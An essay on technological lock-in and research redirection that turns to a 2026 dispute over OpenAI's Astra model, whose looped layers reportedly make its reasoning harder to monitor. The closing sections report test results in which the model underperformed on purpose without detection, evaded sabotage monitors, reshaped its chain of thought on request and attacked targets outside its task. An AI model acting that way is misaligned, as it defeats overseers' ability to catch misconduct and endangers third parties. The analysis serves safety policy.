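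A submarine needs a different reactor from a power station, so the Navy's choice is close to what Arthur calls a historical small event, a cause that has little to do with which technology is best for the market that later adopts it. But the choice was not small, because the Navy alone had enough money to move a technology most of the way to lock-in.

Showing that light water was the wrong choice is harder, because engineers had to compare a design that had received years of investment with others that had not. Arthur describes the same difficulty with cars. Petrol engines pulled ahead of steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better. In 1970, a NASA study concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about as much as a conventional engine and cost no more to fuel. Nobody knows how good steam cars would have become with as much development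 as petrol cars, and a study on paper cannot settle the question.

Supporters of safer designs can leave that question open because they only need to know whether an early lead can last. Light water reactors kept their lead for decades.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in is the keyboard layout. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged his typewriter's keys so that its metal typebars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and finished the layout, whose top row begins with QWERTY. Its early lead was small, with probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Other inventors had already found ways to avoid the jamming, and some typewriters used a layout whose main row could spell over 70% of English words.

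Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and from the start people learned it on Remington's layout. David identifies three conditions that then made the layout hard to displace:

- Technical interrelatedness: the keyboard had to match the layout in the typist's memory.
- Economies of scale: each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists another reason to learn QWERTY, and each trained typist gave offices another reason to buy the machines.
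- Investment that is hard to reverse: typists could not easily relearn their skill.

Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY, although their machines never had the problem QWERTY was meant to solve.

David believed that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard layout. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a rival layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented in 1932. According to these experiments, typists gained enough speed to recover the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work.

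Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. Puffert says they showed that the most dramatic claims came from dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2% to 6%. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also called QWERTY's inefficiency a misconception.

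The critics make the stronger case about speed, but they are less convincing about how QWERTY spread. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation, which depends on typing lessons. They argued that other manufacturers could have offered training with their machines, but produced no evidence that anyone did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant.

### Which kinds of lock-in survive the criticism

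In 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis made a more general criticism, which Puffert summarises. They divided path dependence, the lasting influence of past choices, into three degrees. In the first, an early choice lasts but nobody is worse off. In the second, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but people couldn't have known this in time, or switching would cost more than it gained. In the third, people stay with a worse choice even though they could have avoided or corrected it at a profit.

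Liebowitz and Margolis think the third degree is very unlikely and say that nobody has shown a real example of it. They argue that someone who can foresee that a technology will be better has a reason to promote it. In Arthur's second example, the supplier of B could sell it below cost until it had enough users, then raise the price. Puffert replies that people usually lack this foresight when a technology is new, and that David and Arthur were mostly writing about such cases.

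Supporters of safer designs need to show only that an early choice can last, and all three degrees of path dependence include lasting choices. Even Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular article that disputes David's account of QWERTY, accepts that some things are durable. It objects to the further claim that markets trap people in choices that are no longer appropriate.

The market remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe is also weaker for safety than for performance. A supplier can recover its early losses if later customers will pay for a better product. But a lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who buy nothing from the supplier, and the supplier can't charge those people for it. A riskier design that works slightly better for its users could therefore remain dominant even if everyone knew exactly how the alternatives would develop.

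Lock-in helps supporters of safer research directions only if the safer design gets ahead, because the same forces will keep the riskier design in place if it gets ahead instead.

### What a temporary push can do

If a lead sustains itself, someone can intervene for a while and then stop. Suppose a government in Arthur's second example pays each new adopter just enough to choose B. After 20 adoptions, B's payoff reaches 10, the same as A's, and people start choosing B without being paid. The payments total 63 points.

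If the government waits until 50 people have adopted A, the payoff from A will have risen to 15, and the government will have to pay for 37 adoptions of B, at a total cost of about 207. A subsidy smaller than the gap between the two payoffs has no effect. At the start, the gap is 6 points, so an offer of 5 would persuade nobody.

Arthur reaches similar conclusions about policy. Once a technology is entrenched, small subsidies won't revive its rival, while large ones can drive the entrenched technology out. A government that knows which technology it wants should favour it from the start. Arthur also thinks that a technology's eventual returns may be hard to determine, and that exploring many unknown alternatives is costly.

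Research can become locked in too, because people like to work on whatever is already ahead. Economists call the study of how prices and policy affect the direction of research "directed technical change", and they often apply it to clean and dirty energy. The OECD essay *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* mentions combustion engines and electric motors in cars as two designs that achieve the same practical goal.

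As an invented example, suppose combustion cars score 100 for performance and electric cars score 80. All the researchers work on whichever is ahead and improve it by 5% a year. Without a subsidy, they will work on combustion cars forever. If a subsidy moves them all to electric cars, those cars will overtake in five years, and the researchers will then keep working on them without the subsidy. If the subsidy starts five years later, combustion cars will have reached 128, and electric cars will need ten years of subsidy to overtake them.

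This is the reasoning that Stein-Perlman recalled about safer paths to AI. In the example, if some researchers ignore the subsidy and keep improving combustion cars by 2.5% a year, the push takes ten years instead of five, even with no delay. If electric cars can never get past 95, the researchers will go back to combustion engines as soon as the subsidy ends. A temporary push can therefore make up for a late start, but it can't overcome a permanent disadvantage in performance. A permanent tax or a legal requirement could, because developers would have to consider it in every design choice.

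How long the push must last also depends on the size of the gap. If electric cars started at 98 instead of 80, they would overtake in the first year. This is another reason for a small research team to prefer designs that are already close to competitive.

Switching technologies can also get more expensive every year, a possibility Gans's model leaves out. When it does, a regulator with some evidence of which technology is safer has a stronger reason to act before the harm appears.

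### Chips and the narrowing of AI research

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, are a rough counterpart in AI to the Navy's reactors. Companies designed these chips to display computer games, and researchers later found that they could also run large neural networks. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best idea. The OECD essay, which cites her paper, says that without GPUs other AI techniques might have prevailed. Once one technique is ahead, companies have more reason to invest in equipment and skills that suit it, which extends its lead.

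Hooker's argument complicates Sutton's bitter lesson. Sutton says general methods win because computation keeps getting cheaper, but GPUs made some kinds of computation cheap long before others. A method that needed a different kind of chip could have lost even if it was just as general.

The essay also gives reasons researchers might stay with a dominant technique even when they suspect another would be better in the long run. They have less incentive to improve a second-place technology, and they may choose work that produces results sooner. Competition to set benchmark records or launch products strengthens both tendencies.

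*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger and colleagues, 2020) identified about 100,000 AI papers among 1.8 million articles in an online repository, and used their abstracts to measure how varied the topics were and how concentrated the papers were in a few of them. By every measure, AI research became more diverse from the late 2000s. In the mid-2010s this growth stalled, and diversity began to decline. The number of papers was rising quickly at the time, but more of them were about a small group of influential topics in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

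Klinger and colleagues also compared companies with universities. In 2020, 20% of AI papers had at least one author from a company. Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities, even after adjustment for how many papers they published. Other researchers cited papers involving companies more often, even among papers on the same topic. Some of the most prestigious universities, including MIT and Stanford, also worked on a narrower range of topics than their size would suggest, and were often the companies' main collaborators.

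Klinger and colleagues' results fit the idea of lock-in, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that deep learning was the best approach and researchers were right to concentrate on it. The essay acknowledges this possibility. It also says that the study covered only published work and could not establish whether companies caused the narrowing. The study's data end in 2020, before companies developed the reasoning models and agents they sell today.

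The topics are also much broader than the designs that developers must now choose between. Written and latent reasoning, Scientist AI, and models with separable parts are all forms of deep learning. Research could therefore have narrowed greatly by Klinger and colleagues' measures while leaving all of these options open. Their study gives more reason to doubt the chances of something entirely different, such as the new paradigms that Soares hoped for.

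### How easily developers can replace an AI design

AI designs look much easier to replace than reactors. A reactor can run for decades, while AI companies often replace their leading models in less than a year and can change the design each time. Training methods have already changed quickly. In 2023, Christiano and Habryka were still debating whether developers would train whole agents on final results, and by early 2025 OpenAI had released an agent trained that way. Users didn't have to learn a new skill or buy new equipment when OpenAI changed its training.

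However, a technical choice can outlast all the equipment first built for it. Puffert gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The engineer George Stephenson used 4 feet 8½ inches because he was familiar with it from coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge, but over half of the world's railway routes now use his. None of the equipment built for it in the early nineteenth century is still running. Railways almost never replace all their track and trains together, so new trains have to fit the old track and new track has to fit the old trains. QWERTY similarly survived the move to computers, which have no typebars to jam.

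Short model generations therefore make a design easy to replace only if new models don't have to fit something that lasts longer. The transformer, introduced in 2017, has lasted through many generations of models, and chips, software and researchers' skills have developed around it.

Each of these can put alternative architectures at a disadvantage. Training a model like Coconut is hard to speed up, standard software uses extra memory for looping models, and a team that tries an unfamiliar architecture has to find out for itself what goes wrong, as Geiping and colleagues did.

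But these obstacles are smaller than those a typewriter company faced in 1900. Geiping and colleagues reduced the memory problem and had a working model by their third attempt. They also published what they learned, so the next team can avoid the same mistakes. Shared lessons like these make a design easier to adopt, as Arthur's model would predict, whether the design is safe or risky.

How long a design lasts probably depends on who would have to change to replace it. A company can change its training method by itself, but it may need chipmakers and software developers to change too if it adopts an architecture that runs badly on existing chips. A design can be hardest to abandon when the company's customers have built their own systems around it.

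This last kind of lock-in could protect written reasoning. If customers, auditors and regulators relied on monitors that read the chain of thought, a company that switched to latent reasoning would make those monitors much less useful and might lose business or fail an audit. But if only the company reads the reasoning, it can decide that better performance is worth weaker monitoring. Supporters of written reasoning therefore have a reason to get outsiders to depend on it while it is still the usual way for models to reason.

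Arthur's model fits AI imperfectly in other ways. It has many adopters, none of whom can decide the outcome alone, whereas only a few companies can train the largest AI models. These companies can watch one another, plan ahead and reconsider with every new model. Chance events should therefore matter less than they did for keyboards, and the companies' deliberate decisions should matter more. A company could also reverse an early choice more easily than thousands of separate typewriter buyers could.

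Nobody has measured how long a lead for one AI design lasts, but the expected gain from a safer design depends heavily on it. Suppose a safer design that developers have adopted has a 70% chance of keeping its place each year and never regains it once lost. The chance that developers are still using it is about 34% after three years and 3% after ten. At 90% a year, the figures are 73% and 35%. The formula for expected gain has to multiply the change in the probability of adoption by this chance, because adoption reduces the risk only if it lasts until the systems are dangerous. Even a fairly fragile lead keeps a third of its value if dangerous systems are three years away, but if they are ten years away, only a design that has become hard to replace is worth much.

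## How far can researchers redirect a field?

A lasting lead reduces risk only if someone can help the safer design gain it, which usually means persuading other people to change what they work on. Economists have measured how readily scientists switch topics, mostly in medicine and biology, where grants and publications leave detailed records.

### Paying scientists to change topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, lets many scientists propose their own projects. It also issues targeted calls, which set money aside for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours or treatments for opioid abuse. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies.

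For each call, Myers knew how much money was on offer, how closely the topic matched each scientist's earlier publications, and who applied. Scientists who apply for an unfamiliar topic take on the work of learning it in return for a chance at the money. In an invented example, scientists are as likely to apply for $4 million on a distant topic as for $2 million on a familiar one, so about $2 million in extra funding makes up for the extra distance. Myers's full model also allows for scientists considering their likely competitors.

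In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that a scientist would want about $4 million to change 30% of their work. That is more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants, and the funding calls he studied usually offered $2 million to $3 million. An early draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), instead reported that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which it calls "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

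Scientists' decisions to apply for funding depend much more on how close the topic is to their past work than on the money offered. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a funding call had about 100 times the effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also checked whether the grants changed what the winners published afterward. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years.

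At Myers's price, $100 million would pay for about 25 scientists to change their research by 30%. This overstates the cost of redirecting them, because the same money also pays for research. Myers also found that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost. But a funder who wants more work on a safer AI design would do best to start with people whose work is already close to it. For example, someone who studies the internals of language models could start building monitors for latent reasoning without learning a new field.

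The price may be different in machine learning. Researchers rarely need a new laboratory to change topics, but a funder has to compete with company salaries and may have to pay for a lot of computing power. The short duration of the effect is also less of a problem, because four years covers several generations of AI models and is long enough to develop a design and find out whether it works.

Myers was surprised that almost no major funder pays scientists just to change the focus of their laboratory. Grant recipients nearly always have to produce papers. A fellowship could give experienced machine-learning researchers a year to learn a neglected design without having to publish. This would be an unusual use of money, but it would directly address the cost he measured.

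### When a leading scientist dies

A prominent scientist might influence a field without paying anyone, by making some approaches look promising and others foolish. To measure this kind of influence, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research.

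Azoulay and colleagues used an algorithm to find the articles closest in subject to each paper that one of the 452 scientists had led in the last five years of life. They treated each group of articles as a small subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields. For one of these, the algorithm found 72 articles related to a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of the biologist Ira Herskowitz.

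The comparison group was 31,142 subfields built in the same way around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. Each paper had appeared in the same journal and year as one by a scientist who died, with a similar number of authors and citations, and the two scientists were at most five years apart in age. The two groups of subfields had similar publication trends until the deaths, so any later difference probably came from losing the scientist.

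After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer articles in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Former co-authors had written only about 11% of the articles, so total output rose by about 5%, though that estimate is imprecise. The increase among other scientists grew over the following years and was largest for highly cited articles. They published about 38% more articles that ranked in the top 1% by citations.

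Most of the additional articles came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They studied its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, so the death changed how people approached the subject more than it changed the subject itself. These newcomers mostly did not build on the dead scientist's work, but they rarely overturned it either.

The scientists had seldom kept newcomers out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant review panels, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders did not want to challenge someone so eminent. After a scientist died, outside work increased by about 13% if the scientist had been among the more highly cited of the group, and by about 4% if not. Surviving collaborators may also have discouraged newcomers, especially those collaborators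 who sat on funding panels, but the evidence for this is weaker.

These results suggest that one person can noticeably affect which approaches people try, at least in a subfield with a few dozen articles. They are weaker evidence on whether a leader can take a field somewhere new, because a death removes an obstacle, whereas a supporter of safer AI designs wants a living leader to change their mind and bring others along.

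Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields organised differently, such as particle physics, where expensive equipment concentrates research in a few large teams. Training the largest language models is more like particle physics than yeast biology. The results probably apply better to university research on small models, where a newcomer can test an unfashionable design without a company's permission.

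### Mirror-image bacteria

In at least one recent case, prominent scientists tried to turn a field away from a goal that some of them had been pursuing. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, with left-handed building blocks in proteins and right-handed sugars. Some biologists hoped to build a mirror bacterium, in which all these molecules would take the opposite form, partly because it might help them make new drugs.

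The danger comes from the same reversal, because immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that attack bacteria all depend on recognising the shapes of molecules and might not recognise reversed ones. In December 2024, 38 experts warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium could spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts* reports their main recommendation, that nobody should create such organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe.

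The group published a 299-page technical report with the warning. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several members had treated mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a major US government grant for research on mirror cells. The warning was probably more persuasive because these researchers were giving up something they had wanted.

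Governments and international bodies responded over the next two years. In March 2026, a scientific advisory board to the UN Secretary-General called the risks extraordinarily high and recommended a global forum to work out how to govern them. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. Scientists met in Manchester and Paris, and then in Singapore in September 2026.

The United States went furthest, ending federal funding for what its policy calls dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) dates the policy to 28 July. *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), from ASPR, the US health department's emergency-preparedness office, includes the creation of mirror organisms in the research covered. But the policy does not ban privately funded work, according to CITI Program,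 which trains researchers to follow such rules. Congress would have to pass a law to do that, and no treaty prohibits the work worldwide.

Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion piece by a lawyer, says that the scientists halted progress in their field and that the moratorium has held so far. This is encouraging, but the moratorium has not yet faced a difficult test, because no laboratory has had to stop when it was close to success. The experts thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image molecules, supported their caution but did not expect anyone to make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future.

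Scientists also disagree about how early to stop work that could lead to a mirror bacterium. Mirror-image molecules are useful in themselves because the body breaks them down slowly, but the techniques for making them could also help someone build the organism. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The same skills would be useful for making a mirror cell, though this cell wasn't one and wasn't alive in the usual sense.

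A rule against hidden reasoning in AI would face a similar problem. Some uses of looping add no opaque depth, so a ban on all looping would prohibit some harmless designs. A limit on opaque depth would address the concern more directly, much as the scientists want to prohibit self-replicating mirror organisms but not mirror molecules.

Biologists had also shown restraint in the 1970s. After scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, pioneers of the technique supported a moratorium and a conference at Asilomar in California, which led to safety guidelines for later research. The Asilomar scientists wanted to make a useful technique safe enough to continue, whereas the 2024 group wanted people to abandon one product. Supporters of safer AI designs are asking for something in between, since they want developers to keep pursuing the same capability by another route.

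### Why restraint is harder in AI

According to the Mint piece, the moratorium on mirror life depended on five conditions, none of which AI meets. Researchers agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, the community was small, no country had staked its competitive position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. In March 2023, thousands of people, including Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI, but development continued.

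It probably also helped that the experts thought mirror bacteria would bring limited benefits, because chemists could make the same unusual molecules by other means. Researchers could therefore give up on making the bacteria and still get much of what they had wanted from them.

That letter asked companies to stop their main business, however, while a researcher who opposes latent reasoning asks them only to choose another design. The conditions look better for this smaller request:

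| Condition | Mirror-image bacteria | Frontier AI as a whole | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few groups | A small research community | A few companies carry out most of the largest training runs | The same few companies at large scale, though others can test small versions |
| Distant profits | No commercial investment, and at least a decade of work left | Large revenues already | Possible savings in time and memory soon |
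| Shared judgement of danger | Strong among leading researchers | Weak | Partial: researchers from three leading companies have urged caution |
| A substitute | Other ways to make the molecules | None for the whole technology | Written reasoning |

The small number of AI companies should make an agreement easier to reach, since a handful of executives could negotiate it. But each company would lose more if a rival broke the agreement, and would have trouble detecting the breach. Mirror biologists normally publish their methods, and many need grants from funders who can ask about their work. AI companies release few details of their newest models, so outsiders may learn about a change of architecture only from a leak or a news report.

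A substitute also makes a promise easier to keep only while it performs well. In the small models researchers have compared, written reasoning is still more accurate on maths than continuous thoughts. If a company found that latent reasoning was much better in a large model, it would have a reason to switch and to keep the result secret. Other companies could continue to support written reasoning without realising how much performance they were giving up.

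Korbak and colleagues included people from three rival companies, so some agreement about the danger already exists. But they asked developers only to weigh the loss of monitoring, not to rule out latent designs. The mirror-life group's request was much simpler and easier for funders to turn into a rule.

### Who can influence an AI design

Academics have little direct control over what companies build. Universities can rarely afford to train a model as large as the leading ones, so academics have to persuade someone who can. Their advantage is that every company can read their work. They can compare designs that companies have no commercial reason to compare, as Ferreira and colleagues did with written and latent reasoning, and they can publish results that embarrass a company. Their work can also advance the riskier design, because publishing a working version helps others avoid some early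 mistakes.

A research lead inside a large laboratory is much closer to the decision. They can choose which designs to test on small models, assign people to improve them, and argue about the results before the company commits to a large training run. Colleagues are also more likely to believe a warning from someone who understands how the change would affect performance. But a research lead still answers to executives who care about cost and release dates, and can lose influence by repeatedly arguing for the slower option.

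Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose five companies each build a fifth of the most powerful systems, and a research lead raises the chance that one of them adopts the safer design by 10 percentage points. On average, the safer design's share of these systems rises by 2 percentage points. If the risk is 6% with the safer design and 10% with the other, and falls in proportion to the safer design's share, the lead reduces the overall risk by 0.08 percentage points.

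Suppose an academic paper has a one-in-twenty chance of persuading a research lead to make that effort. If it has that chance at only one company, the expected reduction is 0.004 points. If it has the same chance at all five, the expected reduction is 0.02 points, a quarter of what the research lead achieved. An academic whose evidence is useful to every company can therefore matter a good deal, even though each company will probably ignore it.

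The calculation overstates what both of them achieve if one company using the riskier design is enough to cause a catastrophe. In that case, persuading one company to switch only reduces the number of places where a catastrophe could start, and most of the benefit comes from persuading the last few companies.

Funders can decide which designs get a fair trial. A company will pay to improve the method it already uses, but it has less reason to pay for tests of a competing method, especially if the main benefit is lower risk for the public. Scientist AI, for example, has a detailed theory but no trained system to test it on, so computing power may help it more than another grant for theoretical work. Myers's results suggest that money will attract people from related topics first. A funder can't expect to recruit many of the people who design the largest models, because their employers can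 pay them more.

Of the four, only governments can bind every company in a country at once. The US government could act on mirror organisms by changing the conditions of its grants, without a new law. Grant conditions would barely affect leading AI companies, which pay for their training runs with revenue and private investment. To influence the design of their models, a government would have to pass a law or refuse to buy systems that its staff could not monitor. A purchasing rule would be easier to introduce, but a company could keep a separate model for government customers and use the riskier design everywhere else.

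### Have safety arguments changed what laboratories do?

The clearest success, which predates the current debate, is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety researchers developed it, and AI companies widely adopted it. If Dafoe is right that companies might have found it about two years later anyway, the researchers had a real but temporary effect.

Apart from the dispute over recurrent depth, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is weaker. DeepSeek rewarded its model for reasoning in a single language, which shows that a company will accept slightly worse performance in exchange for readable reasoning. But DeepSeek was not acting on a safety argument, and it did not have to give up a better architecture.

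Safety researchers have had more visible influence on what companies measure. OpenAI published its monitorability tests in the same year that Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build such tests. The tests give people inside the company better evidence for arguments about design, though OpenAI could publish them and still choose the less readable model.

A laboratory can develop a safer method without using it on its main products, as happened with MONA. Researchers at Google DeepMind invented MONA and tested it successfully on one of Google's own models, but advised against using it on the systems of early 2025. Although their company could adopt it, they did not yet think the benefit outweighed the drawbacks.

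## The dispute over recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra model

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that reportedly repeats some of its layers and can therefore do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Researchers, including some at OpenAI, had been warning about such designs for more than a year. The dispute that followed is a rare chance to check the arguments about safer designs against a leading company's decision.

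### Warnings before the release

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the Korbak paper.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, then gave more specific advice in its *Issue Brief* of 27 January 2026. It advised developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequences of reasoning, at least until interpretability tools give overseers as much insight as the text does. It said developers should count the loss of monitoring as a significant disadvantage of latent reasoning. For example, they might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

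The Forum also advised developers not to train a chain of thought to look nice, because the text is useful only if it matches what the model does. It did not recommend publishing the text, since a company that expected the public to read it would be tempted to tidy it up.

The Frontier Model Forum said that other considerations might override several of its recommendations. Two designs that each look safer can conflict. In the Forum's example, process-based training may improve safety but can require developers to reward the written reasoning itself.

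The problem still seemed fairly distant in March 2026, when OpenAI found that its models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor. But OpenAI was already studying whether models could learn to disguise their reasoning when they knew someone was watching.

### What OpenAI confirmed

On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make the model reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development said the technique was recurrent depth. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would release the model with extra monitoring of its chain of thought, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports.

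Pachocki replied on X that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", which OpenAI released in 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* that Pachocki and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of looping so that people could still read the model's reasoning.

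OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, confirmed that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol but did not mention recurrent depth.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Astra repeats some of its layers | The Information, from an anonymous source; OpenAI did not deny it |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible | Pachocki and colleagues, as Kahn reports |
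| Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's | Pachocki, without publishing either depth |
| Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, from its own tests |
| Looping made Astra harder to monitor | Critics, as a suspicion |

### The monitorability results

OpenAI tested Astra in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating there. In the adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text, and took this as evidence that the model could evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

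Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports figures from the longer document that OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI asked models to change their reasoning, such as its style or content, and counted how often they complied. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A high score is undesirable because a model that can change its reasoning on request could also change it to mislead an overseer.

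OpenAI's other main claim was that Astra is better behaved, so there is less misconduct to catch. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its programming agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that is harder to monitor may receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. For example, if both models misbehaved equally often, but the monitors detected 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would still receive half as many flags.

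This is probably not the whole explanation, because OpenAI monitors a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests. The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra completed an attack on targets outside the task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express. These attacks became much less common when the instructions stated that anything not listed was off limits.

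Astra was also the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The release therefore combined weaker monitoring with a greater capacity for harm. OpenAI responded by monitoring every external use of Astra that involves tools, which takes a significant amount of computing power.

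### Whether looping caused the decline

Kahn quotes Pachocki as expecting monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". The figures on controlling written reasoning partly support this view, since compliance rose more than ninefold between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI introduced looping with Astra, something else must have caused that increase.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test of how well models solve reasoning tasks without writing out a chain of thought. Astra's odds of solving a task were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 20% of such tasks (odds of 0.25), Astra would solve about 68% (odds of 2.15). Depth alone may not explain such a large improvement, since the model's depth has at most doubled since 2023.

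OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026 with Pachocki among its authors, examined both abilities. Models became better at reasoning without writing when initial training made them better at predicting text, and after some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make them better at controlling what they wrote. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

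Two months after the dispute began, OpenAI researchers listed architecture as one of several causes. They also called both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. According to Inc. Russia, their study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

These results don't show how much looping contributed to the decline. To measure that, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a model trained the same way but without the loops. It could run a similar comparison between small models with little compute, although the effect might differ at full scale.

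### How alarming the design is

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", Hashim reports. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of apparently breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the decision "potentially reckless". He told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

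Adler's description overstates the advice that existed. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to weigh the loss of monitoring, and the Forum had stated a preference with exceptions. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still needs to write down long reasoning, so OpenAI could argue that it followed the Forum's advice on architecture. Outsiders can't tell whether it followed the advice to reject changes that give up a lot of readability for a little capability, because they don't know how much readability the design gave up or how much capability it gained.

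Several experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications.

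Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems reason in numbers that people can't read and eventually escape human monitoring. Some critics accused them of misleading readers by including a hypothetical technology. Alexander's essay on Astra compares the model with that scenario.

He explains Pachocki's defence with invented numbers. Suppose GPT-4 had 120 layers, and looping gives Astra the equivalent of 180. Nobody complained when earlier models gained layers, and an ordinary 180-layer model would allow just as much hidden reasoning. The danger would come from a very large increase, whether from looping 100 layers ten times or from building a model with 1,000 layers.

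By the same reasoning, doubling a model's depth reduces how much it must write while it works. A plan that needs 1,200 layers of sequential work takes at least ten passes through a 120-layer model, which has to write at least nine words along the way. A 240-layer model needs at least five passes and four words, so an overseer still has something to read, but possibly less of it.

The system in *AI 2027* repeatedly sends its thoughts back to the start without having to write them down. Astra reportedly loops only within the computation for each word, so *AI 2027* anticipated the general direction better than the particular design. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* draws the same distinction. In Astra, hidden state cannot build up without limit over a whole task, and extra loops eventually stop helping. The essay still considers looping a step towards AI systems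 in which more of the reasoning is opaque.

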